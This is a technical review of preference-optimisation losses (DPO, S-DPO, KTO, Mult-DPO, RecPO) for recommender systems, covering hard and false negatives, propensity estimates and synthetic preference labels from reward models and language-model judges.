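Propensities are usually estimates too. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) reports that researchers commonly derive them from how often an item appears in the data. According to *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (2026), such estimates are systematically too low for rarely seen items. If an engineer estimated B's propensity at 0.05 instead of 0.1, B's estimated clicks would double to 400.

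The method fails for a video C that the system never showed. C has no clicks to weight and its propensity is zero, so the calculation becomes zero divided by zero. *Counterfactual Reciprocal Recommender Systems for User-to-User Matching* (2025) formally states that the estimate is correct only if every relevant item had some chance of appearing. A model can still guess C's appeal from similar videos, but the company has to show C to somebody to test that guess. Otherwise, the next model will also have no feedback on C.

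An item's click rate also depends on the items shown beside it. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) simulates showing the same 25 items beside either the most popular or the least popular fifth of the catalogue. Choice models can infer different preferences for those 25 items depending on which group they appeared beside. B may therefore have a higher click rate only because it appeared among weaker videos, and dividing by B's propensity would not correct for this.

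### When do harder negatives help?

A hard negative is a rejected item that the model scores close to the chosen item or above it. Many researchers expect a model to learn more from hard negatives than from random ones, because it learns little from an easy comparison, such as a user's preference for a pasta recipe over a lecture on tax law.

In BPR, a pair has almost no effect on training once the model scores the preferred item far above the rejected one. DPO initially gives every pair the same weight, even if the reference policy already scores the rejected item far lower. Training can therefore spend updates on these easy pairs without changing which items reach the top of the list.

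In *DynamicPO*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found evidence that using too many rejected items can reduce accuracy in a version of DPO that averages over them. They gave a language model lists of 21 items and measured how often it picked the one the user actually chose next. On LastFM music data, accuracy was 62.2% with one rejected item per training example and 63.3% with three, but only 58.5% with 15. During training, the share of rejected items that the model scored at least as high as the chosen one rose from 6.3% to 7.6%, even as the loss fell.

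One remedy keeps only the rejected items that the model currently scores above the chosen one. If there are none, it sorts the rejected items into three groups by score and keeps the top group. This leaves an average of 3.4 of the 15 rejected items. Combining this selection with an adjustable beta raised accuracy from 58.5% to 66.6%.

The benefit of selecting hard rejected items depends on the loss, however. With Chen and colleagues' softmax multi-item loss, accuracy kept rising as the number of rejected items grew, but selecting hard ones improved it by only half a percentage point in the main test. That is less than one test case, since only a tenth of the 1,220 LastFM sequences are used for testing.

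Hard negatives can also make a model worse. In *RosePO*, Liao, Wu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model to pick a user's next film, book or game from a list of candidates. They then used candidates that the model had wrongly scored above the user's real choice as rejected items, or a random item where it had made no mistake. Plain DPO on these pairs was less accurate than fine-tuning alone on all three datasets.

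They suspected false negatives and changed the label to allow for doubt. A small conventional recommender called SASRec gives a score *s_w* to the chosen item and *s_l* to the rejected one, from which they calculate the probability that the label is the wrong way round:

$$\epsilon=\frac{e^{s_l}}{e^{s_w}+e^{s_l}}$$

The training target for the modelled preference is then 1 − ε, as in conservative DPO, except that ε depends on the user and the two items. For someone who loves romantic films, ε is larger when the rejected film is a romance than when it is *Toy Story*. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model picked the user's actual next item.

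| Training | MovieLens | Goodreads | Steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 46.7 | 51.7 | 51.1 |
| Plain DPO, hard negatives | 44.8 | 50.9 | 46.7 |
| DPO with a likelihood term, hard negatives | 50.1 | 53.4 | 52.9 |
| RosePO, random negatives | 46.3 | 52.9 | 52.8 |
| RosePO, hard negatives | 50.5 | 54.0 | 53.2 |

Hard negatives beat random ones when training allows for the possibility that labels are wrong, but the gap on Steam is only 0.4 points. The gap on MovieLens is larger, but with about 94 test cases it amounts to four users. Adding a likelihood term to DPO recovers nearly all of the accuracy that plain DPO loses, even though the term does nothing to identify false negatives. Much of that loss may therefore have come from the falling probability of chosen items rather than from wrong labels.

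The smoothing factor also depends heavily on SASRec. When SASRec ranks the rejected item above the chosen one, ε exceeds 0.5 and training moves the policy against the user's logged choice. On Goodreads, SASRec alone picks the right book 41% of the time, compared with 52% for the language model it is supposed to correct. SASRec was also trained on the same logs, so it has no independent information about books that users never saw.

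Liao and colleagues also changed what the model recommends by varying which items they treated as rejected. Using popular items as rejections more often made its recommendations less mainstream, and rejecting items whose descriptions resembled the user's history made it rely less on superficial similarity. The second approach reduced accuracy on MovieLens to 44.0%, because similarity often helps predict what someone wants next.

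### How hard is too hard?

Huang and colleagues compared rejected items of different difficulty using the same small recommender, which works from product images and descriptions. For each purchase in Amazon's toys category, they took the rejected item from the whole catalogue at random, from the top of the model's ranking, or at random from the model's current top 50, which changes as the model learns. They scored the results with NDCG@5, which gives full credit when the user's next purchase comes first, partial credit for places two to five, and none below that.

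| Rejected item | NDCG@5 |
|---|---|
| None (no DPO) | 0.0495 |
| Random from the catalogue | 0.0491 |
| The model's top-ranked item | 0.0497 |
| Random from the model's top 50 | 0.0521 |

DPO helped little with either the easiest or the hardest choice of rejected item, but drawing it from the top 50 gave an improvement of about 5%. A pool of 50 worked better than pools of 10, 20 or 100.

The researchers argue that the top-ranked item is often one the user would like, so always choosing it repeatedly penalises the same false negative. With a pool of 50, that item comes up in only one draw in 50. This explanation is plausible, especially since the pool excludes only the user's immediate next purchase and can include a toy they bought a month later. But the researchers did not count the false negatives. A pool of 50 also gives the model more variety, which could produce the improvement without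 any reduction in wrong labels.

The risk can be measured more directly in document search, because people can check whether a passage answers a question. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026) cites a study in which up to 70% of the hard negatives were false negatives. Some search methods therefore skip the highest-ranked candidates, and others use a slower model or a language model to remove the false negatives. A recommender engineer can't check as easily, because a toy's description doesn't show whether a particular customer would have bought it.

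Ding and colleagues instead add many more rejected items. Scoring each extra item normally takes more computation by the language model, so they reuse scores it has already calculated for other users in the same training batch whose histories are similar according to SASRec. This effectively increases the number of rejected items per user from three, drawn at random, to 33. The method is approximate because it compares the recipe's probability for user 48213 with another video's probability for a different user.

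They also require a smaller margin between chosen and rejected items when SASRec scores the rejected ones as relevant to the user, because those labels are less certain. They set this margin once per batch, using the average over its rejected items.

On Goodreads, the full method picked the right book 74.6% of the time, compared with 66.6% for the softmax version of DPO. Its accuracy was 67.3% without shared items, and 72.4% with shared items but a fixed margin. Adding shared items to the softmax version while keeping its reference policy raised that version's accuracy to 74.1%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the number of rejected items, and dropping the reference policy contributes little.

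Ding et al. and Hu et al. recommend nearly opposite treatments for a rejected item that closely matches the user's taste. Ding et al. require a smaller margin, so that a doubtful label has less effect on the model, whereas Hu et al. lower beta for that pair, so that the policy can move further. Both report improvements on the same three datasets.

Both can succeed partly because "hard" covers very different items. If 15 rejected items are drawn at random from LastFM's catalogue of 4,606, the hardest will rank about 290th on average. An item in that position is probably a poor match that the model has overrated. Huang and colleagues' hardest negative ranks first out of nearly 12,000 toys, and a reasonable model's first choice is much more likely to be something the user wants. Harder negatives seem to help up to a point, and that point comes sooner when the model is already good.

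Random items are still a serious alternative. *Evidence Before Sampling* (2026) compared them with products chosen by explicit rules in a model that predicts purchases, and measured how well the model separated purchases from non-purchases. With four rejected products for each purchase, the rule-based choices did better, scoring 0.581 against 0.517 for random products. With two, random products scored 0.591, higher than any rule-based run.

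None of these offline tests can fully measure the harm from false negatives, because they count only the user's recorded next choice as correct. If a model stops recommending guitar videos to a user who would have loved them because it was trained to treat the guitar lesson as rejected, its score does not fall. The log contains no clicks on videos the user never saw.

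## How is the loss adapted to lists, several liked items and degrees of liking?

A DPO example holds one chosen and one rejected output, but user 48213's single visit on Tuesday produced more feedback than that. A month of visits would produce hundreds of responses, some stronger or more recent than others. An engineer can split these into pairs, but just 20 liked items and 50 rejected ones make 1,000 pairs. Every pair also counts the same, whether the user loved the chosen item or only tolerated it. Several research groups have therefore changed the loss instead.

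### One chosen item and many rejected ones

S-DPO, the softmax loss that Chen and colleagues introduced, compares one chosen item with several rejected ones at once. It replaces the Bradley–Terry model with the Plackett–Luce model, which covers rankings of any length. In this model, a user picks a favourite from all the items, then a favourite from those that remain, and so on. At each step, the chance of picking an item is proportional to *e* raised to its reward:

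$$P(y_1\succ y_2\succ\dots\succ y_K\,|\,x)=\prod_{j=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r(x,y_j)}}{\sum_{l=j}^{K}e^{r(x,y_l)}}$$

A log doesn't contain a full ranking. Suppose an engineer takes the pasta recipe, A, as the chosen item, and the football clip, the guitar lesson and a random video as the rejected ones. The only claim is that A comes first, so the relevant probability is the sum over every ranking that starts with A. The later factors add up to 1, because the other items must end up in some order, and this leaves only the first factor:

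$$P(A\text{ first}\,|\,x)=\frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+\sum_{d}e^{r(x,d)}}$$

Substituting the policy's log-ratios for the rewards makes *Z*(*x*) cancel, as it does in DPO. If *m_d* is the log-ratio margin of A over the rejected item *d*, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{S-DPO}}=\ln\Big(1+\sum_{d}e^{-\beta m_d}\Big)$$

With one rejected item, this loss equals −ln σ(β*m*), the DPO loss, which is 0.405 at β = 1 and a margin of ln 2. With three rejected items, each at a margin of ln 2, the loss rises to ln 2.5, or 0.916, because A has a 67% chance of ranking above one such item but only a 40% chance of ranking first among four.

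S-DPO pushes hardest against the rejected items whose probability has risen most relative to the reference. If the football clip's margin were −ln 2 and the other two stayed at ln 2, the clip would receive two-thirds of the downward push and the others a sixth each. Chen and colleagues regard this as a built-in focus on hard negatives. At the start of training, however, S-DPO gives every rejected item the same weight, as DPO does.

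The model also assumes that the odds of a user choosing one item over another don't depend on what else is available. A second pasta recipe on the page would probably break this assumption by taking a larger share of clicks from the first recipe than from the football clip.

The original 2024 tests used Llama 2. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model picked the user's next item from a list of candidates.

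| Training | LastFM | MovieLens | Goodreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one rejected item | 63.4 | 49.5 | 63.8 |
| DPO, three rejected items in separate pairs | 64.1 | 49.5 | 66.3 |
| S-DPO, three rejected items | 64.8 | 52.6 | 66.6 |

With the same three rejected items, the softmax loss improves on the pairwise loss by less than a point on LastFM and Goodreads. The gain on MovieLens is larger, but it comes from about three test cases. S-DPO has a clearer advantage in computation, because it scores the chosen item once instead of once per pair, so with three rejected items it scores four items instead of six.

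### Why can more rejected items make a model worse?

Direct multi-preference optimisation (DMPO), another loss from 2024, compares the chosen item's log-ratio with the average log-ratio of the *k* rejected items:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DMPO}}=-\ln\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{d}m_d\Big)$$

Hu and colleagues saw accuracy fall with this loss as they added rejected items. Averaging can cause this, as an invented example shows. Suppose β is 1 and the recipe has a margin of 3 over 14 of its 15 rejected items but −1 over the other, the football clip. The average margin is 2.73, so the loss is only 0.06, even though the implied reward is higher for the clip than for the recipe. The clip's weight in the gradient is about 0.004, whereas with S-DPO it would be 0.62.

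Easy items, which the model already learned to rank below the chosen one during supervised fine-tuning, supply most of the gradient and outweigh the few items that the model still gets wrong. Hu and colleagues call this gradient suppression.

DynamicPO, their remedy, drops most of the easy items and then gives each remaining one its own beta:

$$\beta=\beta_0\left(1+\alpha\tanh\frac{\delta_p-\delta_n-\gamma}{|\delta_p|+|\delta_n|}\right)$$

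Here δ_p is the chosen item's log-probability minus the rejected item's, and δ_n is the rejected item's log-probability minus the average for the easy items. With the paper's settings (β₀ = 1, α = 0.5, γ = 6), beta is 0.53 when δ_p = 1 and δ_n = 4, and 1.13 when δ_p = 10 and δ_n = 1.

The lower beta is meant to let the policy move further on hard items. But beta also multiplies the gradient, so lowering it makes the immediate update on a wrongly ranked pair smaller, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand how the mechanism behaves. The lower beta contributes little to accuracy. On LastFM, removing it reduces accuracy from 66.6% to 65.9%, whereas removing the selection of hard items reduces it to 58.8%.

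They later raised the number of rejected items to 19 and included MPPO, another loss that uses several rejected items.

| Loss | Best accuracy without DynamicPO | With 19 rejected items | With 19 and DynamicPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMPO | 63.3 (3 rejected items) | 59.4 | 68.5 |
| MPPO | 69.2 (5 rejected items) | 66.5 | 70.1 |
| S-DPO | 67.5 (19 rejected items) | 67.5 | 68.4 |

The decline therefore depends on the loss and isn't inevitable with many rejected items. The large gain for DMPO is convincing and also appears with Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. The gain for S-DPO is less certain, because some scores for the same method changed by about two points between runs of the main LastFM experiments on different GPUs.

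### Several liked items at once

S-DPO still allows only one chosen item per example, so the recipe and the street prank can't both be chosen. *Mult-DPO* (Zhu, Steck and colleagues, 2026) requires only that every liked item outrank every rejected one, with no order inside either group. Plackett–Luce can express this, but the calculation has to sum over every possible order of the liked items, and ten items have about 3.6 million orders.

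Mult-DPO uses a simpler probability instead. Each item gets a weight, (π_θ/π_ref)^β, and its chance of being drawn is its weight divided by the total. The method calculates the chance that *k* independent draws produce each of the *k* liked items exactly once. If *P* is the set of liked items and *E* is the set of all items in the example, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mult-DPO}}=-\beta\sum_{y\in P}\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+k\ln\sum_{y\in E}\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}$$

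plus a constant that doesn't affect training. With one liked item, it becomes S-DPO.

Suppose the two liked items, the recipe and the prank, each have a weight of 2, and the football clip and guitar lesson each have a weight of 1. Under Plackett–Luce, one liked item comes first with probability 4/6 and the other comes second with probability 2/4, so they take the top two places with probability 1/3. With independent draws, the probability of drawing both is 2 × 2/6 × 2/6, or 2/9, because the same item can be drawn twice. The independent-draw probability is never higher than the Plackett–Luce probability, so its loss is never lower (here 1.50 against 1.10). Reducing that loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the Plackett–Luce loss.

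That ceiling can become looser as training succeeds. The gap between the two losses is at most (*k* − 1) ln(1 + *A*/*B*), where *A* is the total weight of the liked items and *B* that of the rejected ones, and training raises *A* relative to *B*. Also, once the rejected items have almost no weight, the exact loss is near zero however the liked items divide the rest, but Mult-DPO's simpler loss is lowest when they all have equal weights. It would therefore penalise a policy that had raised the recipe's weight much more than the prank's.

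Zhu and colleagues tested the method on book and film data and on Reddit conversations. For the Reddit data, they treated every item that other users had recommended as a liked item. The models ranked the entire catalogue. The table gives NDCG@5, which here counts all the liked items, for a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters.

| Training | Goodreads | MovieLens | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only (BigRec) | 0.111 | 0.075 | 0.123 |
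| DPO | 0.087 | 0.056 | 0.092 |
| DMPO | 0.093 | 0.056 | 0.098 |
| S-DPO | 0.118 | 0.063 | 0.104 |
| DPO summed over all liked–rejected pairs (LiPO) | 0.125 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Mult-DPO | 0.129 | 0.075 | 0.137 |

Mult-DPO has the highest score among the preference losses on all three datasets, and its lead is largest on Reddit, where examples have the most liked items. The standard errors are between 0.002 and 0.0035, so its lead over LiPO on Goodreads could be due to chance. On MovieLens, it only matches supervised fine-tuning in the top five places but beats it over the top 20 (0.130 against 0.118).

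### Stronger and more recent preferences

An extension of Mult-DPO sorts items into levels by rating and compares each level with all the levels below it, starting with five-star films. On MovieLens, this raised NDCG@5 from 0.065 to 0.073 for a model with 0.5 billion parameters.

Ouyang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-like Preference Profiling in Sequential Recommendation*, keep a single chosen item and vary how far it has to lead each rejected one. Their method, RecPO, divides an item's rating *s* by the square root of Δ, the delay before the user got to it. The required lead is the ratio of the two results:

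$$\gamma_d=\lambda\,\frac{s_A/\sqrt{\Delta_A}}{s_d/\sqrt{\Delta_d}}\qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{RecPO}}=\ln\Big(1+\sum_d e^{-\beta m_d+\gamma_d}\Big)$$

If the user reached A after one unit of time and gave it five stars, and reached the rejected item after four units and gave it two, the required lead is 5λ. Had A earned only three stars, the lead would be 3λ. When γ is 2, a scaled margin β*m* of 2 counts as an even choice, whereas DPO would treat it as an 88% preference for A. Setting λ to zero gives S-DPO. (The paper prints a minus sign before γ in the final loss, which would require less of a lead for stronger preferences. This contradicts its own choice model and is probably a misprint.)

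The delay matters because the training candidate lists include items the user chose later, as well as random ones. RecPO can therefore learn that a film the user would enjoy next month isn't the best choice tonight. Items without feedback have no rating or delay, so the engineer has to supply default values, which determine many of the required leads.

With Llama 3, RecPO picked the user's next item 5 to 11 percentage points more often than S-DPO on each of five datasets. Two other formulas for the margin also beat the existing methods, so the gain doesn't depend on this exact ratio. Adding disliked items to the user's history in the prompt made predictions worse when ratings were left out, but better when they were included.

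Two of the datasets have no ratings, so Ouyang and colleagues used hours played for games and play counts for music. An engineer who used watch time in the same way would require a large lead for the street prank, despite the complaint.

### Learning from single labels

The "not interested" click on the prank is useful feedback by itself, but DPO can't use it until an engineer finds a chosen item to go with it. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, train on one labelled output at a time. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) borrows from prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. If ρ is an item's log-ratio, the loss is

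$$\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma(\beta(\rho-z_0))\big]\ \text{for a liked item},\qquad \lambda_U\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-\rho))\big]\ \text{for a disliked one}$$

The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much each kind of label counts. The reference point *z*₀ estimates how far the whole policy has moved from the reference policy. If training raises the probability of a liked item through a crude change that affects many other outputs, *z*₀ rises too and cancels the benefit.

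Unlike DPO, KTO gives a high loss when a liked item's probability falls, even if a rejected item's probability falls further. Suppose β = 1, *z*₀ = 0, the weights are equal, and the liked recipe starts with a probability of 0.02. If its probability rises to 0.03, its KTO loss is 0.40. If it falls to 0.002, the loss is 0.91, whatever happens to any other item. The DPO loss for the same fall was only 0.22 because the rejected item's probability had fallen further.

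KTO's gradient also shrinks when an item's log-ratio is very far from the reference point in either direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as protection against wrong labels, since a "liked" label may be a mistake if the model has pushed the item far down. They acknowledge that it can also keep the model from learning difficult but correct labels.

For unbalanced data, one recommendation is to weight the examples so that liked ones count for 1 to 1.5 times as much in total as disliked ones. VK's log has roughly 99 likes for every dislike, so each dislike, including an accidental one, would count 66 to 99 times as much as a like.

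In tests on language models, with GPT-4 judging the answers, a version of Llama trained with KTO still beat one trained with DPO after 90% of the good examples were removed.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ToolRec*, used KTO for the follow-up requests suggested by Xiaobu, the assistant on OPPO phones. They considered it impractical to collect chosen and rejected suggestions for identical inputs. They counted a set of suggestions as liked if the user clicked any of them. They also gave more weight to clicks from people who rarely click and to non-clicks from people who often click.

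In a week-long A/B test in April 2026, the click-through rate was 30.95% for the untrained model, 31.67% with ordinary KTO and 31.98% with the weighted version. A language model judged 97.1% of the untrained model's suggestions relevant, but only 95.7% of the weighted version's. The weights also reflect what OPPO wanted to promote. Clicks on suggestions that operate a phone function, such as freeing up storage, were given extra weight, and ignoring those suggestions was given none. Luo and colleagues didn't test DPO, so the experiment can't show whether KTO is better than DPO.

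### Does any version win consistently?

The most consistent result, though modest, is that S-DPO matched or beat DPO with a single rejected item in all the main accuracy comparisons by Chen and colleagues and by Ouyang and colleagues, and in the top-five rankings by Zhu and colleagues. Using several rejected items is probably worthwhile if the loss doesn't simply average them.

How the losses compare also depends on the underlying language model. With Llama 3, S-DPO beat SimPO, which has no reference policy, on two of the five datasets that Ouyang and colleagues used. With Qwen, SimPO beat S-DPO on all five. RecPO was the best preference loss throughout, but only its developers' tests support this. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that four alternatives, including KTO, did not consistently beat DPO, but it compared them on writing product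 reviews in a user's style, a different task from ranking items.

Whether the model chooses from a candidate list matters even more. When it picks from a short list, DPO usually improves on supervised fine-tuning, but in the full-catalogue test by Zhu and colleagues, DPO did worse than fine-tuning on every dataset. One likely reason is that DPO doesn't control which outputs gain the probability that others lose, which does less harm when the prompt names only 20 or so items. *Rank-GRPO* (2025) argues that existing DPO variants mainly suit selection from a small set. In its tests, they did worse than a reinforcement learning method when the model had to write a whole ranked list.

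Supervised fine-tuning can matter more than the choice of preference loss. In *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation*, models given preference training without supervised fine-tuning did worse than models given neither.

Even two results on "LastFM" may not be comparable. SASRec, a small conventional recommender, picks the right item 22% of the time in Chen and colleagues' 2024 test and 67% of the time in Ouyang and colleagues' 2025 test, probably because the two groups prepared different collections of listening data. S-DPO is about three times as accurate as SASRec in the 2024 test but more than nine percentage points less accurate in the 2025 test.

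## Can synthetic preferences stand in for real feedback?

On Tuesday evening, user 48213 saw one page of four thumbnails. If 200 videos were plausible candidates, the system could have filled that page in about 1.55 billion ways, and the log contains the user's reaction to only one of them. Some companies therefore have a model, instead of users, label the pairs that DPO needs. These labelled pairs are called synthetic preferences.

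Synthetic labels are inexpensive to produce and can cover items no user has seen. But their quality is limited by the model's information about users, much of which comes from the same user logs. In most of the successes so far, a user's real choice still determines which answer counts as right.

### Three ways to make a synthetic preference

A reward model stays closest to logged behaviour because engineers train it on past requests. Kuaishou's OneRec uses one to select its preference pairs. For user 48213's Tuesday request, the current policy generates several lists and the reward model scores them. The highest-scoring list becomes the chosen output and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. After a round of DPO, the new policy generates fresh lists and the process repeats.

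The reward model learns the distortions in the log. If clickbait gets long watch times, the model will predict long watch times for clickbait. Pairing the highest-scoring list with the lowest adds a further error. Suppose eight lists are equally good, but the model's predictions contain independent random errors with a standard deviation of 10 seconds. On average, the highest score will be about 28 seconds above the lowest, and DPO will train on that difference as if it were real.

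To use a language model as a judge, an engineer gives it a written description of the user, the request and two outputs, and asks which output is better. The model has general knowledge that the logs don't contain, such as which bands sound alike, so it can assess a new item that has no clicks. But unless the engineer trains it on real behaviour or includes the user's actual choice, its only information about this user is the description, and it may favour whatever sounds plausible.

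A simulator replaces the user altogether. The engineer gives a model a profile, either taken from a real person's history or invented, and the model responds to outputs as that person might. The model can do this over many turns, so the engineer can study a whole session. An error in the profile affects every label the simulated user produces.

### Why fit a separate reward model?

DPO already implies a reward for each item, β times its log-ratio, so an engineer could score new lists with the trained policy itself. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) compared this implicit reward with an explicit preference model in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, using chatbot answers instead of recommendations. They used a reward model built on Mistral-7B in place of a human labeller, so they knew the true probability of each preference.

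Ordinary DPO trained a small language model directly on the labelled pairs. The iterative version first fitted a preference model to the same pairs, then had the policy generate several new answers to each prompt, paired the best with the worst according to the preference model, and applied DPO. After three rounds, the iterative version had beaten ordinary DPO at both model sizes. The separate preference model estimated the true probabilities more closely than DPO's implicit reward did, and it was more accurate at evaluating newly generated answers.

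This is surprising, because a model fitted to the pairs can't contain more information about preferences than the pairs do. The preference model also began from the same checkpoint as the policies, so it had no initial advantage. Zhang and colleagues conclude that preferences are easier to learn as a separate score than through the policy's own probabilities.

One likely reason is that probabilities must add up to 1. If training on the pasta recipe and the football clip makes both less likely, as DPO often does, other videos become more likely. The implicit rewards of those videos then rise, even though user 48213 has expressed no opinion about them. A reward model's scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so it can change its score for the recipe without raising any others.

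Zhang and colleagues accept that training on new outputs also helps, so the preference model accounts for only part of the advantage. Their labels were also designed to follow the Bradley–Terry model, which clicks do not follow. They propose a method that trains without new outputs and uses the preference model's probabilities to soften the original labels. It performed about as well as iterative DPO and cut training time by about 42%.

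### Shopify's judge

Shopify, which hosts online shops for millions of merchants, has tested judge-labelled preferences in detail. *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (Kangaspunta, Hajji et al., 2026) describes SID-LLM, a model that generates product semantic IDs for both search and recommendation. Synthetic labels enter its data before any preference training. For 61.9 million early training examples, Shopify's existing search system found products for real queries and a language model rated their relevance. The engineers combined these ratings with a quality score, then recorded good products as clicks and the best ones as purchases, although no customer had clicked on or bought them.

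The preference experiment covered search only. A small language model, fine-tuned as a judge, scored how well each product matched the query and, where available, a summary of the buyer's tastes. The engineers treated products scoring above 0.71 as positive and those below as negative. They then trained copies of the same starting model in three ways.

- **Cross-entropy**, the loss used in supervised fine-tuning, raises the probability of positive products. Their weights grow steeply with the judge's score, so a product scoring 0.90 gets 2.7 times the weight of one scoring 0.85.
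- **Cross-entropy plus DPO** also compares positives with negatives, with β = 0.1. Pairs count for more when both scores are far from the threshold. If a query has one product of each kind, scores of 0.91 and 0.51 give the pair a weight of 0.96, while 0.72 and 0.70 give it only 0.03.
- **Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO)** is a reinforcement learning method. The model proposes 32 products for a query and the judge scores them. Training makes products that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

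The first two methods used products from logged result pages, and a variant of the second also used products that the starting model generated, up to 200 per search. GRPO instead collected scores for new proposals as the model changed, 12.8 million over the whole run.

The table gives two measures for the top ten results. Judged relevance combines a language model's grade for each result with some credit for ratings, popularity and sales. Purchase recall is the share of the products customers bought that appear in the top ten.

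| Training | Judged relevance | Purchase recall |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.2811 | 0.2840 |
| Cross-entropy, logged results | 0.2930 | 0.2767 |
| Cross-entropy plus DPO, logged results | 0.2937 | not reported |
| Cross-entropy plus DPO, with generated products | 0.2950 | 0.2745 |
| The same, with double weight on DPO | 0.2950 | not reported |
| GRPO | 0.2970 | 0.2782 |

Cross-entropy alone achieved three-quarters of GRPO's gain in judged relevance. Adding DPO on the logged results raised the score by 0.0007, well below the 0.002 that the engineers consider meaningful in practice. Using generated products raised it a little further, but that run also changed the data and the training schedule. Kangaspunta and colleagues say they would need a cross-entropy run with the same generated products to credit DPO with any gain. GRPO's lead over the best DPO run is 0.0021, just above the engineers'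 threshold, and it comes from single runs with different training budgets.

Purchase recall fell by 2–3% with all three methods. Kangaspunta and colleagues point out that customers can't buy products they never saw, so a better alternative doesn't count towards recall. The judge may also be giving high scores to products that match the wording of a query but that customers don't want. The fall in recall doesn't show which explanation is right. Judged relevance doesn't either, because the engineers have yet to verify that the judge used for evaluation is independent of the one used for training.

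Judge labels produced a larger improvement in reranking. The engineers trained a small ranking model to imitate a bigger judge and used it to reorder the generator's 250 candidates, which raised judged relevance from 0.2811 to 0.3365 and purchase recall from 0.2840 to 0.3450. Some of the relevance gain comes from a quality score that is part of both the final ranking and the relevance measure, but that overlap can't fully explain why the top ten contained more of the products people bought.

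In an A/B test on the home feed of Shopify's shopping app, adding SID-LLM raised orders by 7.95% and the number of buyers by 8.60%. This shows that the system is useful, but it does not show whether preference training contributed, because the test compared the feed with and without the whole model. The feed also uses a different version of the model from the one in the judge experiment. Shopify's A/B tests in search also supported deployment, but it has not published the figures.

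### When the judge sees the answer

In *RecLAIF*, a 2025 workshop paper by He, Choudhary and colleagues, Mistral-7B makes recommendations and a much larger language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, judges them. Mistral first learns to imitate Claude's recommendations. It then writes two different answers to the same request, each with a short list of items and reasons. Claude scores both answers for relevance, diversity and explanation and picks a winner. DPO trains Mistral on the pair, and the cycle repeats. On one dataset, the gains levelled off after about three rounds.

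In the music task, the judge's prompt includes the artist the user chose next. The relevance score therefore measures closeness to a logged choice, and the judge's own assessment matters mainly for diversity and explanation. Including the logged choice makes the labels more reliable, but it limits the method to requests where the log contains the user's next choice.

On LastFM, the trained model put the right artist first 51% of the time, compared with 41% for Claude and 30% for untrained Mistral. On Amazon beauty products, the figures were 39%, 28% and 13%, although that dataset has only 253 users. Claude had access to the user's next choice when judging but not when recommending, which helps explain why the smaller model outperformed it.

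The tests don't include DPO trained on the logged choices alone, so they don't show how much the judge contributed. Chen and colleagues' S-DPO reached 65% on LastFM data without a judge. The comparison is rough because the two systems use different language models, and SASRec scores 36% in He and colleagues' test but 22% in Chen and colleagues' earlier test.

Claude also graded the explanations in the final evaluation. Every model scored between 86 and 89 out of 100, and on beauty products the trained model scored slightly lower than untrained Mistral. Training on Claude's feedback therefore did little to improve the explanations, even by Claude's own grading.

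### How well do judges match users?

A judge that can't see what the user did has to predict it. Ziabari, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested this at Netflix in *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment*. They gave a language model a user's viewing history, the time and device, and one row of recommended titles from the homepage, and asked whether the user would play something from that row or skip it. They took the correct answers from logs. For example, if a user played a title from the fourth row, they counted that row as a play and the three rows above it as skips.

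A capable language model first generated arguments for both outcomes, a play and a skip. Of 1,246 pairs of arguments, 960 contained no invented facts. In one case, the argument for a play was that the user had recently watched light-hearted films, and the argument for a skip was that the user's longer history favoured intense ones. The user skipped the row. The model had the relevant facts but could not determine which mattered more to this user, so filtering out hallucinations would not fix the problem.

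Changing the prompt helped little. On data with equal numbers of plays and skips, Llama 3.1 8B predicted a play three times as often as a skip. It predicted a play 20 times as often when asked whether the user would skip the row, and 34 times as often when asked for a detailed analysis of viewing habits. Asking for brief reasoning before the answer helped most.

Training on real outcomes worked much better. For DPO, the chosen output was the answer that matched what the user did, and the rejected output was the opposite answer. In the version with reasoning, a larger model wrote an argument for each answer. The table shows the improvement in macro-F1 over asking the untrained model for an answer without reasoning. Macro-F1 is an accuracy measure that gives plays and skips equal weight.

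| Training | Answer only | Reasoning, then answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 0% | 4.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12.2% | 11.4% |
| DPO | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 30.6% | 32.2% |

The best version matched Netflix's existing evaluation model, which depends on many hand-built features. DPO provided most of the improvement, and almost all of it could be achieved without written reasoning. The reasoning is also weaker evidence about users than it looks, because the larger model was given each outcome and then wrote an argument to support it.

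Ziabari and colleagues report only relative improvements, so we don't know how often the judge is right. The judge was trained and tested only on rows that Netflix's recommender showed. Its accuracy is untested on rows the recommender would not have shown, where synthetic labels would be most useful. It is also trained to predict plays, which measure engagement rather than satisfaction.

### From invented users to real people

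Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested simulated preferences more directly in *FSPO*, though outside item ranking. They trained a language model to answer everyday questions, such as what to do at the weekend, in a way that suits the person asking. They invented 1,500 users with descriptions based on age, gender and region, then used language models to write the questions and possible answers and to label which of two answers each invented user would prefer.

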